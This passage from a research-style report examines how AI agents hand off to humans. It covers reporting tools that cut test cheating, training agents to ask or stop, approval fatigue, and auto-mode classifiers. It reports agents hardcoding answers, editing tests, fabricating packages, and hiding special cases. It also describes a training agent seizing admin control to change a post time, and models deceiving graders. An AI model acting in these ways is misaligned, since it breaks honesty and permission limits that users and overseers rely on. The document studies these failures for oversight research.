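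No human answered any of the reports. The tool returned a fixed receipt saying that the report was in a queue for human review and that the agent could stop. The agents therefore changed their behaviour because they were given a way to report problems and told that a person would read the reports. If an operator kept the tool but stopped reading the reports, the rate of cheating would probably stay as low for some time, but no one would repair the tests or do anything else that depends on a person.

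### How far the results reach

Nine problems is a very small sample, and cheating rates varied widely among them. With neither tool nor policy, agents cheated in 2.5% of runs on one problem and 77.5% on the contest-date problem, which alone accounts for 31 of the 85 cases. In Gomez's main analysis, which allows for differences between models and problems, the odds of cheating with neither were about nine times the odds with both. A more cautious analysis gives a ratio of 5.6, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 14.6. Even the low end is a real effect, but its size on other kinds of task is unknown, because all nine problems come from one benchmark and one competition site.

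Gomez also chose models for their tendency to cheat, leaving six others out of the full experiment because they cheated in less than 8% of the screening runs. This makes sense for studying how to reduce cheating, but the average model would have less cheating to reduce. The screening runs also appear to serve as the baseline for most of the models. This probably inflates the baseline slightly, since a model that happened to cheat more than usual during screening was more likely to be selected.

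GPT-4o, an older model less capable than the ones it graded, judged the programs for cheating. A mechanical check caught edits to the test files, so the judge's errors mainly affect the count of programs with answers written into them. GPT-4o was also the monitor, and a stronger monitor might have found more faults by itself, in which case the reports would have added less than 10.1 points.

The tool alone did not help every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated in 11 of 45 runs with neither the tool nor the policy and in 13 with the tool, while GPT-5.6 Luna went from 7 to 8. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. But Flash also cheated more under other measures, in 14 runs with the policy alone and in 22 with the short instruction. An operator who adds a reporting channel should therefore check its effect on the model in use.

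### Other experiments with a way out

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary whether an agent can call for a human. None seem to keep the reporting channel the same while varying whether the agent is told that someone is on duty, or whether an answer arrives in time.

The closest earlier experiment is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that no program could pass them honestly. In one version, two tests required different results from the same input. Some agents could submit a phrase that flagged the task for human intervention. With this option, GPT-5's rate of cheating fell from 54% to 9%, and that of another OpenAI model, o3, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Flagging ended the run, so an agent could not cheat afterwards. Gomez's agents could continue after reporting, but they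 cheated in only two of the 154 runs with a report, which suggests that the early ending does not fully explain the lower rates of cheating.

Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, reused Gomez's tool and policy on a different job. Agents had to set up a piece of software that needed a package they could not obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent made a fake package or changed the tests. Matter ran two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 times each under every condition:

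| Condition | Qwen3.5-Plus: runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Luna: runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Tool | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Policy | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Policy and tool | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Policy with a rule against fake packages | 14 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| The same policy and rule, and tool | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Neither model used the tool without a policy. The general policy did not mention fake packages, and Qwen cheated every time until Matter added a rule that did. With that rule in place, adding the tool and the instruction to escalate cut the number of runs in which Qwen cheated from 14 to 2. A channel seems to work best when the agent also knows exactly which action it should report instead of taking. The exact numbers mean little because each condition had only 16 runs, spread over two impossible jobs, but the drop is too wide to be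 chance.

In another of Matter's conditions, a stricter prompt told agents to stop and explain if they could not obtain a package, but they had no reporting tool. Qwen cheated in only 3 of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it hit the 60-step limit. When Matter added the reporting tool and ended the run after a report, Qwen never cheated, and 15 of the 16 runs ended with a report of failure. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI identifies "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as a contributor to a serious incident and says it is now rewarding models in training for stopping safely.

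The software around the agent also affected whether it used the option to report a problem. Matter moved the strict prompt, the reporting tool and the automatic stop into SetupX, an existing program for this kind of job. Qwen cheated in 7 of 16 runs when it had to request a report in SetupX's own text format, and in none when every action, including reporting, was a standard tool call. In a second program, Repo2Run, switching to standard tool calls reduced cheating only from 15 runs to 13. The cheating stopped when Matter also replaced the program's original prompt, which put more emphasis on passing the tests, and removed a reminder after every step to pass them.

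Other agents can undermine a reporting channel too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents working in teams could report a faulty test instead of cheating. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's shared record, 94% cheated as well. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the fault in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiment shows that agents can ignore an open channel when they have evidence that cheating succeeds. It does not show what removing the channel would do, because Vaid did not vary the option to report.

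In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) told some agents that a human auditor would review every change to their files, which is different from giving them someone to report problems to. The notice had no statistically significant effect on cheating after correction for the number of comparisons. Three of the models cheated in most of their runs. These three recognised the conflict between the test and the instructions in their reasoning in 95% of runs, but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

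Asking agents for a report can recover some of what they leave out. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, examined 55 runs in which Claude models had passed an impossible test by writing a special case into the program. Without being asked, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned the special case in none of their 52 runs. When Ghosh asked for a final report to the user, the models admitted it in all 55. An operator without a reporting tool could easily add such a request. But the request comes after the agent has finished, so it cannot stop a harmful action, and somebody still has to read the answer.

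## How handoff behaviour is trained

Giving an agent a reporting tool or a written policy changes its surroundings but not the model itself. Developers can also train the model to ask or stop, either by fine-tuning it on worked examples of the right behaviour or by using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

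### Why rewarding finished work discourages asking

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a finished task and 0 for anything else. An agent has to choose between two database columns, either of which could hold the figure the user wants. A guess earns half a point on average. Stopping earns nothing, and neither does asking if nobody in the training setup can answer. Even a guess with a 1% chance of success has a higher average score than either, so the training procedure favours guessing.

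The grader also scores a lucky guess as highly as an answer the agent knew to be correct. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh and colleagues make this complaint about existing coding benchmarks, where an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores as well as one that checked.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training case in which an agent went further than guessing. The agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an update time of exactly noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time, and a sensible employee would have reported the problem. The agent instead discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training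 runs for the model involved in its July 2026 security incident.

OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that an agent can solve every task in the intended way. A grader that checks only the result will therefore sometimes reward a workaround when the agent should have handed the case to a person.

### Teaching the calculation by example

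In *Act or Escalate?*, DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller of the two Qwen models they tested, to work out the cost of acting before deciding whether to escalate. Every training example applied Chow's rule in the same steps: read the accuracy stated in the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error (measured in human reviews), and escalate if the result is above 1.

The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, and treated an error as 2 to 50 times as bad as a review. After training, the model made the better choice by that measure in 100% of test cases in almost every condition. The lowest score was 98.3%, on hotel bookings with the costs stated in dollars. The model also scored 100% on film ratings, which were not in the training examples, so it had learned a general procedure. These scores measure how well the model chose between acting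 and escalating, not whether its predictions were right.

When DiSorbo and Ju withheld the accuracy figure, the score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

The 84% figure overstates how well the model judged individual cases. If an error counts as much as two reviews, the escalation threshold is 50%, so a model that invents an accuracy of 80% will act. If an error counts as much as eight or more reviews, the threshold is at least 87.5%, and the same invented figure leads the model to escalate. Those choices are usually right regardless of the case. At four reviews the threshold is 75%, so the right choice depends much more on the case, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Because its invented figures varied so little, it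 must have treated most cases alike when errors had the same weight relative to reviews, which an operator could do with a fixed rule.

The lower figure better reflects deployment, where an agent rarely has a stated accuracy. DiSorbo and Ju argue that another tool might supply the accuracy, and an operator could also estimate it by checking past decisions of each kind. But an operator who has both the accuracy and the costs can do the multiplication in one line of code. The hard part is estimating the accuracy, which this training didn't teach the model to do.

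### Rewarding good questions

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. It worked on the tasks from their benchmark, which have facts missing, and could call the ask_human tool. Their measure of question quality, Ask-F1, gives one score for a whole run, which says little about any single question. They therefore split it into parts:

reward = 0.3 × (useful questions) − 0.1 × (useless questions) + (blockers found ÷ all blockers)

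A useful question targets one of the task's blockers, which are gaps the agent cannot fill by itself. A useless question is irrelevant or repeats one that the agent has already resolved. Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent asks five questions, three of which uncover different blockers. It earns 0.9 for the useful questions, loses 0.2 for the useless ones, and gets 0.75 for finding three-quarters of the blockers, for a total of 1.45. An agent that asks nothing gets 0. One that finds four out of five blockers by asking 50 questions gets 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, so asking too many questions can score worse than asking none.

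The weights still favour asking. With four blockers, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a useless one subtracts 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker. Asking that readily would annoy a busy expert, but it seems a reasonable starting point for models that hardly ask at all.

Trinh and colleagues trained the model separately on 120 database tasks and 120 programming tasks, then tested it on 30 new tasks of each type. After training, it found a larger share of the blockers on both types, and a larger share of its questions were useful. It also passed more tasks, although passing was not part of the reward. Training on one type also improved its questions on the other, but by less than training on the same type did.

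The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to notice what it cannot work out. The transfer from database tasks to code is good evidence for this, since a model that had merely memorized which database terms tend to be vague would not ask better questions about code. But the same team made both types of task, with the same kinds of blocker and the same question tool, so the model may partly have learned how to use that tool. The test also had only 30 tasks, so a single task changes the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points.

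### The price in needless questions

All of those tasks contain blockers, so the model never trained on one that it should complete without asking a question. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) included both kinds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial tables, and about 16% of the questions were ambiguous. For example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward" without giving a year, and the table covers both 2018 and 2019.

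Li and colleagues tested two additions to a reward for the quality of the model's final answer. A timing bonus added 0.3 if the model asked for clarification of an ambiguous question, and subtracted 0.3 if it didn't ask about an ambiguous question or asked about a clear one. An information bonus depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigned to the correct answer. This bonus was larger for "Which period are you asking about?", which got the year, than for "Could you provide more context?", which got only a restatement of the question.

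| Reward | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| With information bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| With timing bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| With both bonuses | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The top row shows that rewarding good answers does not teach a model to ask clarifying questions, even when someone is there to reply. The model was first fine-tuned on about 1,300 example conversations that included such questions, and after that it never asked any. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries, so a model that almost never asks has few chances to learn that asking earns more reward.

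Training with both bonuses produced the best answers and the most needless questions. In 1,000 queries, 160 of them ambiguous, the model trained with both would ask for clarification on about 140 of the ambiguous queries and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so most of its questions would be unnecessary. The model trained only on answer quality would ask on about 14 and 29. The bonuses therefore add about 315 questions to catch 126 more ambiguous queries, or 2.5 questions for each one. The extra questions are worthwhile if a figure from the wrong year would spoil a tax return. The model asked less often in two general-knowledge tests, on only 5.6% and 9.4% of questions.

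A developer can reduce needless questions by paying for justified silence. *PACT* (2026), a method for robots that assist people, gives 1 point for correctly acting without asking and −1 for acting when a question was needed. Asking costs *c*, and a needed question earns 1 before that cost. If *p* is the robot's chance of being right without asking, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 on average and asking is worth 1 − *p* − *c*. Asking is better when

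*p* < (2 − *c*)/3

If *c* is 0.2, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 60%. A developer who chooses the rewards therefore also sets an escalation threshold, even without calculating it. With this formula, the threshold is only 67% even when asking carries no penalty (*c* = 0), whereas Chow's rule would then send every case with any doubt to a person. A developer who borrows a reward formula from another job should check that its threshold suits the new job.

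### Paying agents to stop

A clarifying question helps only if the agent can finish the task once it has the answer. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity evaluation behind the July 2026 incident. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on a task, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they spent more effort. In August, OpenAI said an agent facing a corrupted, broken or impossible task should request clarification or stop safely.

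To teach this, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when necessary. OpenAI also plans to train models to be more honest about their uncertainty and failures. The August announcement gives no results for the graders, so it doesn't show whether they have changed how the models behave.

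How often an agent learns to stop depends on the size of the reward for stopping and the condition for earning it. If finishing earns 1 point and stopping always earns 0.5, the agent does best to stop whenever its chance of success is below 50%, even on hard tasks it could sometimes have solved. Rewarding stops only on broken tasks removes this problem, but the grader must then know which tasks are broken, which is difficult when a developer cannot find all the faults in its own training tasks.

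### What developers' written rules ask for

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* from September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than get around the rules.

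Microsoft's rule and OpenAI's August statement both allow unfinished work. OpenAI's statement applies when an agent cannot do a task as set, while Microsoft's rule applies when a model could finish a task only by breaking a rule. The agent that had to change the time on a post faced both problems. Under OpenAI's approach, it should have asked about the time or stopped, and under Microsoft's, it should have left the time wrong.

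Asking about the time would have been a handoff, as long as the question reached someone who could change the task. Leaving the time wrong would have been abstention unless the agent also told somebody. A model can follow a rule about failing safely without telling the user that it failed.

Microsoft had not yet used its draft code of conduct in training, so there is no evidence of the draft's effect. The company sought public comments on it in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is due to guide model development from 2027. A grader that scored only finished work would give zero to a model that followed either company's rule and full marks to one that found a workaround. Training would then discourage models from following the rules, however clearly they were written.

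### Learning to please the grader

A model that is rewarded for asking questions may learn to ask whatever the grader accepts. In Trinh and colleagues' training, another language model judges whether each question counts. It credits a question with at most one blocker, so an agent that lists three gaps in one message gets credit for one. A manager might well prefer the single message, but three separate questions would earn more credit. The judge also rejects about 9% of valid questions. Trinh and colleagues used the same judge for training and testing, so their results don't show whether people would find the trained model's questions more helpful.

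Li and colleagues tested one version of this risk by letting the model in training, instead of a frozen copy, score how useful the replies to its questions were. The model then asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. Each setting had only one training run, but the difference is large. The result supports keeping the scorer separate from the model it scores.

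A separate grader can still have weaknesses that a model learns to exploit. OpenAI found that models in its incident tried to deceive automated graders, for example by printing misleading output, but it found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. If such a model is rewarded for reporting broken tasks, it has a reason to call a hard task broken. OpenAI plans to reduce behaviour that exploits graders, but its announcement does not mention any test of whether models can fool the safe-stopping graders this way. Human reviewers could test this by checking a random sample of stops.

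### Training with a helper who always answers

The models in both sets of question experiments trained with a simulated person who always replied, so their training didn't teach them what to do when no one answers.

Some rewards could make this worse. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a scheme that subtracts 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that targets none of the missing information. But on the last turn, a wrong answer loses 1 point and asking another question loses 2, so a model that still lacks the facts it needs does better to guess. This sensibly discourages endless questions to a helper who has already answered, but if the helper never replied, the same penalty trains the model to make something up.

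Li and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when the helper is missing. They made their trained model answer general-knowledge questions without letting it ask anything. It scored 56.2 and 25.9 on two tests, compared with 54.0 and 25.1 for the original model, so training it to ask had not damaged its direct answers. But most of these questions were probably clear enough to answer without asking, so the results give little evidence of how a model behaves when it needs a fact and cannot get it. Li and colleagues say they have yet to study noisy or human replies.

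People who are willing to help may still be unavailable. For example, *PACT* limits how many questions a robot can ask each day, which protects people from interruptions but leaves the robot to act alone after that. A developer could prepare a model for this by leaving some of its questions unanswered during training. The grader would then reward the model for saving its work, recording the question where a person will find it, and avoiding steps that nobody could undo.

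## Usage records from coding agents that stopped asking for approval

The makers of coding agents have removed most of the steps where a person had to approve an action, and have published figures on how people and agents behaved before and after. Anthropic's Claude Code used to require approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and each prompt was a small handoff to the user.

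### Why people stopped reading the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for the loss of attention that repeated approval prompts cause. Users accepted 93% of prompts at the time, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which is better evidence of how closely they review requests. They evidently push back on some kinds of request, although they may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

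Many users had already found ways to avoid the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often have run with no check at all.

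Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who use coding agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. These answers are self-reported, so the true level of care is probably lower. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference. A tool that learns what to allow from a user's past clicks could therefore be learning from approvals the user gave without paying attention.

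Reading the approval prompt doesn't always help, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let actions run without prompting, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One example in the paper is a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. A person can judge that request only by reading the script.

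### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on interactive Claude Code sessions and on nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API, from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve, meaning they approved no individual actions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

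More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. They cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so a user who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted less supervision from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each action.

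Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Others stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), because they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%), or because they had changed the requirements (5%). If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

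Claude stopped on its own for different reasons: to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), or ask for credentials or access (12%). Only 11% of its stops were to seek approval before acting. Claude classified these reasons from the transcripts, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking them against the underlying sessions.

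Anthropic's study found that on the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often as it does on the simplest ones, and also more than twice as often as people interrupt it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the first comparison, while Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports the second. Anthropic acknowledges that neither comparison shows that Claude asks at the right moments. Laboratory tests with known gaps are better suited to measuring that.

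People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls made through the programming interface on the simplest tasks, and in 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, so a rule that relies on it will tend to fail on the longest jobs.

### How auto mode replaced the prompts

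Auto mode hands most approval decisions to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks an action before it runs. The classifier doesn't check file reads and searches, actions permitted by a narrow user rule, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. It checks other actions, such as shell commands and web requests.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It has to judge whether the user authorized the action, not just whether the action would serve the user's goal. For example, a request to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code) does not authorize deleting the ones on a shared server. The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier reasons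 at more length before deciding.

After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route without asking the user to decide. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user interface, as in an unattended overnight run, it shuts down because it has nobody to ask.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the built-in starting mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

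### What the error rates measure

Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode, and they answer different questions:

| Cases | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions that the classifier blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | Dangerous actions that it allowed | 17% |
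| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | Dangerous actions that it allowed | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from a study with paid testers | Dangerous commands that it would have allowed | 11% |

The top three rows come from Anthropic's description of the original design, and the last from its August tests. The chance that a session ends in harm also depends on how often an agent attempts something dangerous, so none of these rates measures it.

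The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous action that everybody missed. Those may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

Anthropic accepted some of these misses to reduce interruptions. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the longer review cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the longer review would prevent about 810 wrong blocks per 10,000 actions and let through about one more dangerous action. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the missed action does, since deleting a customer database is far worse than deleting a scratch file.

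In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The user might have approved something similar earlier, or asked for a general tidy-up without mentioning the step that would overwrite shared work. Approval prompts are strongest in these cases, because a user who is paying attention can say in one click whether they consent.

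The August study tested how often people refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

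Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, accepts that the classifier works better than constant prompting but points out that it would still have let through the other 11%. The testers refused only six of those 116 commands, so having them check every action too would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. On this evidence, a fatigued reviewer adds very little to a classifier, and the remaining risk needs another safeguard, such as keeping important data out of the agent's reach.

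The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer looking at a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its earlier article, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been approving every action carefully.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but people chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag. If those systems flagged trivial problems more readily in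 auto mode, a smaller share of its flagged sessions would contain serious harm even if auto mode were no safer.

Anthropic sells the product that these figures describe. Outside firms ran some of its other tests. In one, all 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions failed, but Anthropic commissioned that evaluation, and Willison wants more independent confirmation. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. They attribute this result to a different workload from Anthropic's.

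### Similar changes in Cursor and Codex

Cursor, another coding tool, has made a comparable system its default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. They contrast this with some business customers who previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked.

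The 7% is a share of chats and the 40% is a share of actions, so they are not directly comparable. If 40% of actions needed approval, a chat with ten actions would almost certainly contain an interruption. The reduction in nuisance is therefore probably larger than the two percentages suggest. Cursor's 7% also differs from the 9% in Anthropic's autonomy study, which is the share of turns in which a person chose to stop the agent. If nobody were watching, Anthropic's figure would fall to zero and Cursor's would stay the same.

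Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from internal sessions and on synthetic cases of serious misuse. They don't report what share of dangerous actions it missed, so their figures show that the tool rarely interrupts people but not how often it should have.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a typical pattern in OpenAI's internal use of Codex with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without permission. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its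 instructions. OpenAI warns that the system does not guarantee security and cannot monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox.

### Where the saved attention goes

The case for removing approval prompts is that people can look closely at only so many things. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who reads each of five requests to one who has clicked through three hundred and approves a malicious action among them. The decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the idea that long runs of prompts wear people down, but it doesn't show that people who see fewer prompts read them more carefully.

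*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people block more excessive actions when they see fewer approval prompts. In its experiment, people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another reviewed only the ten that a model had referred to them, including all seven excessive ones. The group with 18 prompts blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, and the group with ten blocked 53.9%.

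Fewer prompts did not lead to noticeably closer scrutiny, although Yan did not formally test the difference between these two groups. The whole session took about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for fatigue to set in. Some participants may also have been happy for the assistant to do a little extra. For example, most people in both groups approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few would call a failure of oversight.

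A third group set rules in advance for whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each kind of action. They chose to be asked in 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that reached them. People seem to like keeping the decision for themselves even when they end up approving the action.

People seem to shift their attention to other parts of the work. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Together with the high rejection rate for plans, this suggests that people concentrate on the stage where they can change the most. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents mid-task, and 52.3% said they check the result at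 the end. But 40.2% said they let the agent run with little monitoring.

The timing of the check matters most when an action is hard to reverse. The robotics company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and leave finished code for engineers to review in the morning. That review can catch bad code before anyone uses it, but it comes too late to stop an overnight deletion. For such actions, the approval prompt was a person's last chance to notice a problem, even if most people noticed nothing at most prompts.

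### What a classifier can take over

A classifier can do much of the work of correcting individual actions, and may do it better than the average tired user. It is still weak at judging what the user meant.

The classifier can also help an operator learn about problems, since it can record every block and the reason for it. But somebody has to read those records, and they omit dangerous actions that the classifier allowed. Suppose an agent deletes a backup that nobody needs until the following spring. The logs show a finished task with no blocks or interruptions, so the session looks like a success. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot observe real-world outcomes from its session data. An operator could find some of these cases by checking a sample of the actions that the classifier allowed.

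The user can still interrupt the agent, change its rules or return to manual approval. The classifier can block an action and, after enough blocks, end the run, but it cannot judge whether the whole project is a mistake. The user, however, needs to know that something is wrong before stepping in. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, then saw the agent carry on by another route and could not tell whether it had respected the refusals. When a classifier refuses the requests instead, the user may not even know that the agent made them.

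Programmers keep most of their recourse, because they can override many decisions and undo changes to the code. A colleague whose files the agent deletes, or a customer whose data it exposes, does not have those options. They never saw the approval prompts either, but when a person had to approve each action, they could at least ask who had approved it. In auto mode, they may learn that the user approved a general task and a model approved the step that caused the harm.

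Human refusals also provide examples for improving the system. Anthropic drew its 52 real cases of overstepping partly from sessions in which employees had refused an action. Auto mode removes the prompts and, with them, most chances to refuse, so the company will have to search for test cases or rely on actions that someone noticed afterwards.

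## What companies reported after cutting human customer service

A company that uses a chatbot for customer service often can't tell whether the bot helped, because customers leave the chat whether they got an answer or gave up. Companies that cut human service staff have published figures on how their bots performed, but what those figures show depends largely on how the companies counted customers who left.

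### What containment counts

Containment is the share of contacts that end without a human agent joining. Companies like the measure because every contained contact saves staff time and software can count it without a customer survey. The industry site CX Foundation (2026) groups it with deflection, a similar measure of contacts kept away from staff, and argues that service suffers when companies make raising these numbers their strategy.

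Suppose 100 customers contact a company and the bot contains 80 of them, meaning they never reach an employee. If 20 of those 80 gave up and the bot solved the other 60 problems, its resolution rate is 60%, but a company that treats containment as success will report 80%.

Containment can also rise while service gets worse. Suppose 20 of every 100 customers reach staff, who solve 90% of the cases they get. If the company makes the option to talk to a person harder to find and ten of those 20 customers give up, containment rises from 80% to 90%, although the bot solves no more cases than before. If the company instead offers a person to everyone who is about to give up, containment falls to 60% and nearly every customer gets help.

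| Arrangement | Contacts contained | Bot solves | Staff solve | Nobody solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 60 | 18 | 22 |
| Option to reach a person hidden | 90 | 60 | 9 | 31 |
| Person offered before customers give up | 60 | 60 | 36 | 4 |

A manager who looked only at containment would choose the middle row, which is the worst for customers. It would also cost less to staff than the bottom row, since employees handle 10 contacts instead of 40.

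The 20 customers who gave up are also hard to find in the records, because some people who close the window halfway through a conversation already have what they came for. Counting repeat contacts catches some failures, but it misses customers who never come back, and those who ask their bank to reverse the payment may never appear in the service department's data. A fall in repeat contacts could mean better answers or more people giving up. The company can ask customers afterwards whether their problem is solved, but those who gave up may be the least likely to reply.

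### Klarna's reduction and partial correction

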